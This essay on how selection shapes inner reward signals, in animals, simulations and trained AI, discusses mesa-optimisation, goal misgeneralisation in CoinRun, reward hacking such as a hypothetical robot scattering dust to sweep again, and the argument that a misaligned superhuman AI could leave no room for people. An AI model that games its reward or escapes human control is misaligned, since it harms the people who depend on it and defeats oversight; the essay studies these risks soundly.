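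The best value of *y* therefore measures the animal's error, not the importance of food. If the animal judged both chances correctly, the best value would be zero, however badly it needed to eat. The average error alone does not determine the best value. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the individual overrates an option on average but still benefits from a push towards it, because it underrates the option when the choice is close. They also find that the push can be very strong where the individual's own information is nearly worthless, as with the urge to blink, which people can resist for only a few seconds.

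Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change preferences more easily than it can improve the estimates, because a mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take a vast number of changes. They admit that a single rule for all evidence is unrealistic, but their conclusion needs only the weaker assumption that people's errors differ from one kind of situation to another, which is hard to deny.

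The same reasoning could explain why people want status for its own sake, if they misjudge how rank leads to mates and surviving children. But Samuelson and Swinkels work out only the case of food, and Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet definitively explained why people care about status.

Their model offers an explanation of temptation. Suppose that eating a steak raises the chance of success from 50% to about 56% on average, whether the steak is on the table or at the end of a hunt. The value of a hunt varies a lot, so a hunter's bad feeling about one is often right. The value of a steak on the table varies less, so doubts about eating it deserve less weight. In this example, the best push is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak on the table. If the pleasure of eating has to be the same in both cases, selection can still produce both pushes with a pleasure of 1/8 and a penalty of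 1/4 for leaving food in plain view. Someone with these feelings would rather keep the cashews in the cupboard to avoid the penalty, even if sure of resisting them.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, apply similar reasoning to disappointment. People tend to choose as though an outcome will please them more than it does. This gap may be useful if present feelings have to adjust to past experience without distorting plans for the future. These models show what selection could favour, but they can't show that it happened this way. Temptation and disappointment were also well known beforehand, so explaining them is a fairly easy test of the models.

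### Breeding a reward function

In a computer simulation, researchers can run selection and then examine the inherited signal. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in 1991 with simulated creatures that lived on a grid among plants, predators, trees and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. The first, which was inherited and stayed fixed for life, rated how good the creature's current situation was. The second chose the creature's actions and learned to favor those that had led to better ratings. The researchers wrote no fitness function, so selection happened only because creatures that ate enough had offspring and those that starved or met a predator died.

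Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed by those that only learned, then those that only evolved. Ackley and Littman suggested that a good rating is simpler to inherit than good behaviour. One weight can rate plants as good, but approaching them takes a different response for each direction a plant might be in. In one long-lived population, selection at first most strictly preserved the genes for rating plants. Later, approaching plants became inborn, and selection preserved the genes for that behaviour more strictly than those for the ratings. An inherited signal can therefore decay once other parts serve the same function.

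Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in 2009 which reward a designer should give a learning program to get a high score. They tried many rewards other than the score itself, let a new agent learn with each one for a fixed lifetime, and recorded its score. In one of their worlds, food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The score counted only the time the agent was not hungry, but the best reward penalised thirst. In another world, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life, and the best reward included a bonus for opening boxes, so agents had learned to open them by the time the food appeared.

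The best reward differs from the score here because the agents have short lives and a simple learning method. An agent that already knew how its world worked could do just as well by pursuing the score directly. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model also needs an extra value only because of its limits, though its limits are different.

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used the same division in a far harder setting, a team game of capture the flag played in the first-person view of *Quake III Arena*. A win or loss provides little information for training a network with millions of weights, so each of 30 agents had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, and learned from these during matches. A second process compared the agents by whether they won, and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones and their internal rewards. In a tournament with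 40 human players, the trained agents had a rating of about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players. Gwern notes that points alone would have been a risky objective, because an agent can collect many points while its team loses.

In all these experiments, the reward stays the same during an agent's life, or at least during a match. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let rewards change from mother to offspring in a simulated ecosystem and set no goal for the population. The creatures learned by reinforcement to move, eat plants and mate. Their initial rewards were 0.3 per unit of food, 1 for an offspring and −1 for dying early. They also got 0.3 for each coin, although coins were useless and took time to collect.

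Each creature inherited its rewards from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. If the mother had collected more coin reward than expected, she passed on a slightly higher reward for coins, and if she had collected less, a slightly lower one. This rule only makes daughters more inclined to do what their mothers did, without using any information about whether coins are useful.

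Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to more than 100. At a constant supply of 50 or more, populations without learning had always died out, because the creatures collected coins when they needed to be eating and mating.

| Condition | Populations that survived | Final reward per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, with or without learning and changes to body genes | 0 of 80 | 0.3 |
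| Learning and updated rewards, without changes to body genes | 18 of 22 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse by more than half but did not prevent it, because the creatures were getting better at something that was killing them. When the rewards were updated, some families at first valued coins more and more. Those families had fewer offspring, so the reward for coins fell across the population. When Bailey replaced the coins with "vitamins" that supplied energy and helped reproduction, the reward for them rose to its maximum of 1, and the reward for ordinary food dropped from 0.3 to 0.13 or less.

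The updating rule could have inflated every reward without improving anything, but Bailey saw no such trend when the coin supply was constant. The rewards did not arise unaided, since Bailey wrote the rule and chose which things could carry a reward. Bailey also doubts that an observer could read a population's real needs from its final rewards. A high reward for eating might have helped because it left less room for a competing species, and an observer could not tell this from the size of the reward.

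Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied an outer search to the learning rule itself and reported the results in *Nature* in 2025. The rule was a network that took an agent's recent experience as input and determined how the agent should adjust its behaviour and its predictions. The outer search trained agents on 57 Atari games and changed the network in whatever direction increased their total reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also did well in games not used in the search. The researchers had not specified what some of the predictions should be about, and some of these rose shortly before large rewards or changes in the agent's behaviour.

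### A slow criterion and a fast signal

In each of these cases, Gwern sees a slow outer criterion shaping a fast inner signal. The outer criterion evaluates whole systems by what ultimately counts. It needs many trials but cannot be wrong about whether a system succeeded. The inner signal needs few trials but can be wrong by any amount.

| System | Outer criterion | Inner signal | A way for the signal to be wrong |
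|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Reproduction | Taste, hunger, pain | Sweet food that isn't nourishing |
| Firm | Bankruptcy | Number of daily users | Users who never pay |
| Capture-the-flag agent | Winning matches | Rewards for events in the game | Points collected while the team loses |
| Language model trained with PPO | Reward for the finished answer | A second network's estimate of that reward | Sentences that only look like progress |

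The last row shows how an inner signal can misdirect credit in PPO. Suppose the second network's estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 70% after a sentence such as "now the pattern is clear", but the real chance hasn't changed. In the simplest version of the method, the training program gives that sentence an undeserved credit of 0.2. If the answer then fails, the later text gets a penalty of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

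Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues measured such errors in 2024 by running many continuations from the same point and comparing the results with the second network's estimates. Using the estimates to choose the best of several possible next steps was barely better than choosing at random. The models were small, and the finished answers keep correcting the second network. But the language model it has to follow is also changing, and the second network's errors direct the training in the meantime.

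Gwern uses the scheme to explain why pain hurts. The physician Paul Brand tried for years to make gloves and socks that would warn people who had lost the ability to feel pain, many of them through leprosy. The devices measured pressure and heat and signalled a risk of injury. Patients ignored the signal when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Gwern concludes that a warning people can overrule doesn't protect them from their own bad plans, so pain has to affect their decisions whether or not they want it to.

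For this reason Gwern treats the painfulness of pain as an outer criterion. That is right relative to a person's plans, but relative to reproduction, pain is another inner signal and can also be wrong. Chronic pain can last for years with no injury to protect, and bedsores develop because lying still doesn't hurt enough.

### Mayflies on asphalt

In what ecologists call an evolutionary trap, a signal that used to be reliable leads animals to prefer something harmful after their environment changes. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics described one in Hungary, where mayflies were mating above dry asphalt roads and laying their eggs on them, where the eggs dried out and died. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, and asphalt also reflects such light, sometimes more strongly than a stream does.

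The researchers confirmed the cause with test surfaces. The mayflies gathered at shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly, and largely ignored pale or matt materials. Solar panels attract them in the same way. In 2010 Horváth and colleagues reported that dividing panels with white lines, which break up the polarised reflection, reduced their attraction for aquatic insects by a factor of 10 to 26.

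Female mayflies use polarised light to find water, and a road can provide a better signal than a river. A female dies within days at most, before any of her eggs would have hatched, so nothing in her life distinguishes the two. Eggs laid on asphalt leave no descendants, so selection can favour mayflies that avoid roads, but only if some inherit a tendency to do so. A mayfly that ignored polarised light altogether would miss the rivers as well.

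Australian black snakes show that such a correction can happen. The cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935, is poisonous enough to kill a snake that eats it. In 2006, Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that black snakes from places with toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to their poison, than black snakes from places without toads. In laboratory tests, they found no sign that individual snakes learned to avoid toads or built up resistance, so selection probably caused the change, in fewer than 23 generations. The population could change without any snake learning from eating a toad, because some snakes were already less willing to eat toads or more resistant to the poison.

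An individual can correct the mistake itself if it survives a warning. Toads also kill northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators. Researchers have fed quolls pieces of toad containing a drug that causes nausea, and these quolls survived longer after release than quolls without the training.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same difference to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. An inborn fear is most useful where experience gives no warning. Suppose that crossing a certain swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous the first time, but someone who falls ill stops eating it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day for two years has about a 52% chance of dying, and each crossing they survive makes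 it seem safe.

Correction by selection also has to keep up with changes in the environment. In some of Bailey's runs, the creatures' bodies could evolve as well as their rewards. When the coin supply grew slowly, 9 of 12 such populations survived, but when it grew about 1.4 times as fast, none of 12 did. Most populations with updated rewards and unchanging bodies survived at both speeds. Bailey suggests that mutations made the creatures' traits more varied, and that under the pressure of so many coins, a harmful combination of genes did more damage than a helpful one did good. Selection had time to remove the harmful combinations in the slow runs, but the populations in the fast runs died out first. The populations in the slow runs ended up larger than any others in the experiment.

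## How alignment researchers used and disputed the argument, from 2007

Unlike mayflies and Bailey's simulated creatures, people have had a concept of reproductive success since the nineteenth century, yet most still make little effort to maximise it. In November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published essays that discussed Tooby and Cosmides's remark about adaptation-executers and asked why evolution had not produced people who care only about passing on their genes. Such people would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would lose interest in sweets as soon as sweets harmed them.

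Yudkowsky's answer in *Thou Art Godshatter* was partly that brains have been able to represent genetic fitness, a subtle idea, for less than two centuries. By the time they could, selection had already given people appetites for food, sex, status and much else, each of which had correlated with reproduction. Selection for fitness alone had produced creatures with many goals, none of which was fitness itself.

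### Optimisers inside optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to neural networks. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. But if training produced a network that planned, both the training algorithm and the network would be optimisers. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

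The training algorithm scores only what the network does:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{outer}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce. The outer objective evaluates the behaviour, while the inner objective appears only in the network's own choice of behaviour. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things then get the same score, and the difference shows only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. So the criterion that selects the network doesn't measure its objective, and the network normally doesn't receive that criterion either.

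Sometimes the score contains the missing information but selection does not use it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends on the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses both press as often as they can, so training favours neither.

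Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when training would produce search. It measures effort in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. The training algorithm has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring different behaviour. It can spend them all on ready-made responses, or spend $f(x)$ of them on a system that does $x$ bits of searching in whatever situation it meets. The total effort per situation is

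$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The results below assume that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

In the model, search is barely worth building for a system that faces ten situations, but a system that faces a thousand relies on it entirely. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that it simplifies a great deal.

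They expect a searching system to pursue a proxy for much the same reasons that Robson, Samuelson and Swinkels gave for evolved desires. A child who cared only about its genes would have no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it realised that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Nothing early humans saw or heard revealed the existence of DNA, so selection could have made them care about it only by building a model of DNA into them.

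A proxy goal can stop producing the intended result even though the system itself hasn't changed. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an imaginary cleaning robot that values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again.

Hubinger and colleagues called evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They also thought that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

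### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response, objecting that Hubinger's definition covers only one of two things people call optimisation. In selection, a process can produce any candidate, score it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which makes one flight. Each correction the missile makes changes which corrections it can make later, and the flights it might have made instead are hypothetical.

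Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program acts as a controller in the game, since it can't take a move back, but it selects each move by searching through positions in a model of the game. That search is only as good as the model, while the opponent tests the program on the real board. Selection can also produce controllers, such as an animal or a neural network trained in a simulator and then installed in a robot.

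The boundary between selection and control is hard to draw. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but pays for every pull, as in control. Demski considers several definitions and prefers one based on whether only the end result matters or every step does, but says he is still somewhat confused.

Even a rough distinction shows a gap in the definition of a mesa-optimiser. The definition excludes plants, since they have no apparent search or represented goal. A trained system that also lacked these could still powerfully steer events in a bad direction, and an inspector looking for an internal search would find nothing. Demski thinks such a system could be badly misaligned but would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

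### The gradient gap

A few months later, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asked how a controller could learn at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. To learn, a system needs an update, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. Predictions come with updates. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the forecast should have been higher.
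3. Actions do not. The result doesn't show which action was responsible, or what a different action would have brought.
4. A system that learns to act must therefore get its updates from something that already has them. It learns to predict how well actions turn out, and then moves towards actions with better predictions.

A delivery driver can use the river road or the hill road and expects either to take 35 minutes. The river road takes 40. The driver can't tell from this whether it was the wrong choice, but can tell that the prediction was five minutes too low. The driver then tries the hill road, which takes 30 minutes, and corrects that prediction too. Correcting the two predictions has given the driver a reason to prefer the hill road.

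Demski calls the difference between prediction and action the gradient gap. Closing the gap requires a model, which the system also has to learn. Judging which parts of its thinking are useful may take the sophisticated thinking that the system is trying to acquire. Predictive learning offers a way around this circularity because it can start from nothing.

Demski conjectures that agents therefore need two levels, one that learns to predict and one that learns to act. The predictions must get credit only for accuracy. If the driver's forecasts also got credit for being good news, optimistic forecasts would spread without making any delivery faster, much like the parasites in Holland's bucket brigade. He finds this arrangement unsatisfying because a predictor that ignores practical concerns may spend its effort on things that don't matter, and because an agent that pursues both accuracy and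 reward seems to have two goals.

He makes an exception for evolution, which needs no predictions because genomes that reproduce more become more common, and this change is the update. A programmer who imitates evolution can't get an update this way, since the programmer has to decide which variants reproduce. An animal can't use evolution's update within its own life either. If the conjecture is right, evolved animals need the two levels even though evolution does not.

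Policy gradient methods are the best test of the conjecture, and Demski added a discussion of them after readers raised the point. One such method, REINFORCE, learns without predicting anything. Many of its updates go in the wrong direction, as in the game of Pong, but on average they favour the better action.

So a second level isn't logically necessary. But the method seems to need situations that recur, and Demski regards restartable simulators and separate episodes as models in a loose sense. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this description, since its training used no second network but sampled many outputs for the same question, which is a kind of repetition that a driver setting out on a particular morning doesn't have.

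He also discusses a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can learn within a single life, without restarts. The system compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average and undoes its latest changes if the recent average is lower. But if rewards are falling for reasons outside its control, it treats every change as a failure and undoes it. A learner with a model could allow for the decline. The conjecture is therefore too strong if it covers every learner, but reasonable if it is limited to learning well from one life in a changing world.

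### The agent that ran past the coin

PPO has Demski's two levels. One network, the critic, learns to predict reward and guides the training of the network that acts. The two levels can follow different proxies.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The only reward is for collecting the coin.

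Langosco and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end of the level in training and moved it to random places in testing. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a loss of skill.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The researchers think the extra 3.63 points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it.

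In training, running right and collecting the coin always earned the reward together, like parts A and C when every variant had both or neither. The experiments also confirm that selection can distinguish such parts when they vary separately. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level still learned to find them throughout the level.

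Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by showing it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that followed those estimates would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The agent had learned to move right even though the critic that trained it had learned to value the wall.

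Another of their games has keys and chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Unlike running right in CoinRun, collecting keys had never been perfectly correlated with reward, but it was useful and frequent enough to become a habit.

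These agents were small networks playing simple games. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, because an agent can head for the wrong place without searching for a plan. "Move right" describes the agents' behaviour but does not imply that they represented a goal.

### What reward does to a system

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many people misunderstand reward, which in policy gradient training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. If it had no thoughts about the button, the reward could not strengthen them. When the robot later finds out what the button does, it will use its existing aims to judge whether to press it, and pressing it doesn't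 serve the aim of putting rubbish in the bin.

Turner considered the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. He answered, as in the red doors example, that selecting for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, so a desire for reward has no advantage over a desire to clear up rubbish.

The answer depends on the word "always". Suppose the button-presser rewards the robot whenever the floor looks clear. On 95 days out of 100 the robot has to use the bin, but on five days the bin is full and only pushing the rubbish under the sofa earns the reward. A robot that aims at binned rubbish then collects 95 rewards and a robot that aims at reward collects 100. A few misplaced coins taught the CoinRun agents to care about the coin, and a few mistaken rewards could teach a robot to care about reward in the same way. (They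 could equally teach it to care about floors that look clear, which also earns 100.)

Turner also claims that genes cannot directly make a person want something abstract. Genes can build a sensor on the tongue and connect it to a signal that strengthens behaviour. But a concept such as "my descendants" forms as a child learns about the world, and different brains may store it in different places. The genome cannot locate the concept to attach a desire to it, so our more abstract values must develop through learning guided by simpler signals.

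Genes can still be connected to a learned concept indirectly. Newly hatched chicks tend to approach anything shaped roughly like a head and neck, and then learn to recognise the particular animal they have been following. The inborn tendency contains no information about their mother, but it usually leads them to her because she is the most likely object of that shape nearby. Turner's claim rules out a direct connection but leaves open how accurate an indirect one can be.

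Gwern objected that Turner's argument about reward applies only to learners without a model of the world, a narrow and mostly obsolete kind. People and current language models can use such a model to plan. An employee who reads about a new bonus may change how they work before receiving it, whereas a learner without a model would first have to earn the bonus by chance. Gwern concludes that people and language models do optimise reward. But the employee responds because they already want money, and the ability to plan doesn't by itself create that desire. Gwern has also acknowledged that learners with models may end up not optimising reward, and that learners without models may end up optimising it.

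In his original argument, Turner assumed that a system starts out with no thoughts about reward. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how training on human text could supply such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins, allowing reward to strengthen them. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens, and some test whether models keep track of how they are graded.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "reward" in two senses. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx points out that researchers who use reinforcement learning to explain natural agents want reward to be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner argues that a system can have such a signal without trying to achieve reward.

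### Did evolution fail with humans?

By 2022, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were citing contraception as a warning about AI. Selection had optimised people for genetic fitness, but once people became clever enough, they invented ways to have sex without having children.

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI safety, replied in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the thing selected for. He imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of an allele for light colour, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder keeps the moths that look light enough, which are all of the 36, three-quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If every moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the light allele leaves an average of 45 copies and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5.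 These numbers are the alleles' fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than light colour. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) also argues that fitness, under each of four common definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

The traits that selection favours also change. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. In bacteria, selection can favour producing a toxin and its antidote, then only the antidote, then neither, and then both again. AI developers can keep their criterion fixed, so Sotala expects an AI to pursue what it was selected for more reliably than people do.

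He is right that "evolution optimised us for fitness" makes a shifting process sound like a fixed instruction. But a system can fail to learn even a fixed criterion. In CoinRun, the agents were rewarded for reaching the coin throughout training, and they still ran past it in tests.

Sotala also denied that people have turned against what selection favoured, arguing that they still want sex, want children and want to look after them, and that they have always limited family size, sometimes by infanticide. Gwern answered that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already borne the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. He then pointed to sperm banks, where some donors have fathered hundreds of children simply because they had an unusual wish to do so. Nearly all other men pass up the same opportunity, including those who understand exactly what it would do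 for their genes. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a desire to use them.

That reply explains the behaviour well, but it also describes what worries the other side. People act on desires that once correlated with reproduction, and those desires don't extend to a new and much more effective way of reproducing. Old motives can also lead to entirely new behaviour, as when doctors eradicated smallpox. Sotala says that people from any period would understand why someone might want to end a disease. This is somewhat reassuring if an AI shares human motives, but the argument from evolution doesn't establish whether it would.

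Quintin Pope, who had worked with Turner on his ideas about reward, thinks that people in such debates are looking for a "true objective" that selection processes don't have. He recommends looking at the behaviour that training strengthened. By that standard the CoinRun agents were consistent, because they ran to the right in both training and testing. Pope also cites a 2023 study by Anqi Li and colleagues of programs that learn from fixed records of behaviour. Some of these programs learned to perform well even when the rewards in the records were all zero or had the wrong sign, so the behaviour in the records mattered a great deal.

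Pope's approach is a useful corrective, but it is easier to apply after the test than before it. Before the test, "runs right" and "goes to the coin" both accurately described everything the agent had done. Even someone who knew its whole training history would have had to guess which description would still fit.

He has a stronger objection to the comparison with evolution. Selection acts on genomes, which build a brain and its inner signals, and the brain then learns most of what it knows in one lifetime. Training a neural network directly and repeatedly changes the weights that produce its behaviour. Training is therefore more like a childhood than like the history of a species. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety research, also considers learning within a lifetime the better analogy.

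Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, went further and called humans an example of successful alignment. Evolution produced a powerful new kind of optimiser, the human brain, and there are now more than eight billion people. If intelligence had made our ancestors stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of intelligent species that died out because they had too few children. Cannell argues that alignment should be judged across the whole species, because selection works by producing varied individuals, some of which are bound to do badly. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* makes a similar point, that human genes have made many copies of themselves without people needing to want this.

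Byrnes separates three claims that people in this dispute tend to conflate. The first is that a system trained on a criterion need not desire it. This is true, since most people don't want as many descendants as possible. The second is that such a system cannot desire it, which is false, because somebody surely does want that. The third concerns how likely a trained AI is to fail catastrophically at what its developers selected it for, if they take no special precautions. Byrnes refuses to give a number without knowing the learning algorithm, and thinks AI training will differ too much from human evolution for evolution to be much of a guide.

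He also shows that Cannell's verdict depends on what counts as success. The history of life so far is equally consistent with a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules and one that rewards copies of the information in DNA, whatever they are made of. If people one day moved their minds into computers, evolution would have failed completely by the first standard but might have succeeded by the second. Observers of CoinRun knew the criterion for success and had to guess only the agent's objective, whereas observers of evolution have to guess both.

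*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* contains the objection that evolution also made bacteria and trees, and the reply "so what?" The reply is fair if the claim is only that selection can produce a system with aims other than fitness, since one example is enough, but it is weaker if the claim is about how often this happens. Counting only humans leaves out bacteria and trees, which were selected for billions of years without acquiring any aims of their own, as far as anyone can tell.

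### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Selection gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food. An observer who knew this might have expected people to love some natural source of fat and sugar, but would have struggled to predict ice cream, and struggled even more to predict sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They argue that the relationship between a powerful AI's training and its preferences would be similarly complicated, that engineers couldn't foresee those preferences, and that an AI pursuing them with superhuman ability would leave no room for people.

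The philosopher William MacAskill replied that developers have tools evolution lacked. They can test a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can give detailed feedback instead of a single score for a whole lifetime, and they can look inside the network. They are also trying to give the model particular goals, whereas evolution had no aims. In CoinRun, misplacing a few coins during training was enough to fix the problem. But the researchers already suspected that the agents might be following the wall, and somebody training a general-purpose system would have to think of a vast number of such possibilities.

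The book's conclusion needs several steps, and the fact that a system cannot observe its own successful parts supports them very unevenly:

- **Different objectives can earn the same score.** This follows directly from selection by results. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the score can't separate them.
- **The system acquires one of the wrong ones.** This needs a premise about which objectives are easier to learn. CoinRun and the taste for sweetness are examples, but nobody has a general theory of when it happens.
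- **The wrong objective leads to different behaviour in use.** This depends on how far the world departs from training, and so on how well developers choose their tests.
- **The system pursues it competently and nobody can stop it.** This is a claim about how capable AI will become and how closely people will supervise it, on which hearts, moths and video games provide little evidence.

Giving the system the missing information would not be enough to make it pursue fitness either. A man who knows all about sperm banks knows what selection favours, but that knowledge does not change what he wants. He can pursue reproductive success deliberately only if he has the information and also wants to succeed at reproducing.

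## Whether a system can find out by examining itself, from 1977

Biologists learned what natural selection favours by comparing organisms, and nobody could have learned it by looking inward. Everyday choices seem different because someone who prefers one pair of stockings to another can usually explain why, and it is natural to assume that they know the reason from observing their own decision.

### Stockings and swinging cords

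*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) tested this assumption by changing something in a situation and asking people whether it had affected them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

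The effect of position shows up only in the combined choices of many people, but each shopper made one choice from one arrangement. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair. So "because it was on the right" would have been the wrong answer for some of those who picked it.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, people typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint. Maier had also established that twirling a weight on a cord was no help as a hint, but the people who saw him do this before he swung the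 cord all credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible. They gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. Average ratings of emotional impact with and without each description differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who read the crib description thought it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. Since both groups gave the same wrong answer, they were probably using the same general ideas about what upsets readers.

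The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would have an effect were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies did not prove people's reports could never be accurate.

Later work supports that last reservation. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make choices such as which home to rent, inferred from those choices how they had decided, and compared the results with people's own accounts. Accuracy varied a lot, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. A likely reason is that someone choosing a home attends to the rent, whereas hardly anyone notices where stockings lie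 on a table. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly distinguishes reporting information that one attended to from explaining why it led to a decision.

People can explain a choice incorrectly even when they paid attention to it. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

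*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests knowledge of what caused a decision, when only the process of deciding is a proper subject for introspection. This may be a good defense of introspection in general, but it doesn't show that introspection can find successful parts, because whether a part contributes is a question about causes.

### Asking a language model about its habits

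Researchers can train a known habit into a language model and then ask the model about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make either risky or cautious choices. The examples contained only choices and no descriptions such as "I like risk". When asked about themselves in a fresh conversation, the models described their new attitude to risk with significant accuracy. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to describe themselves.

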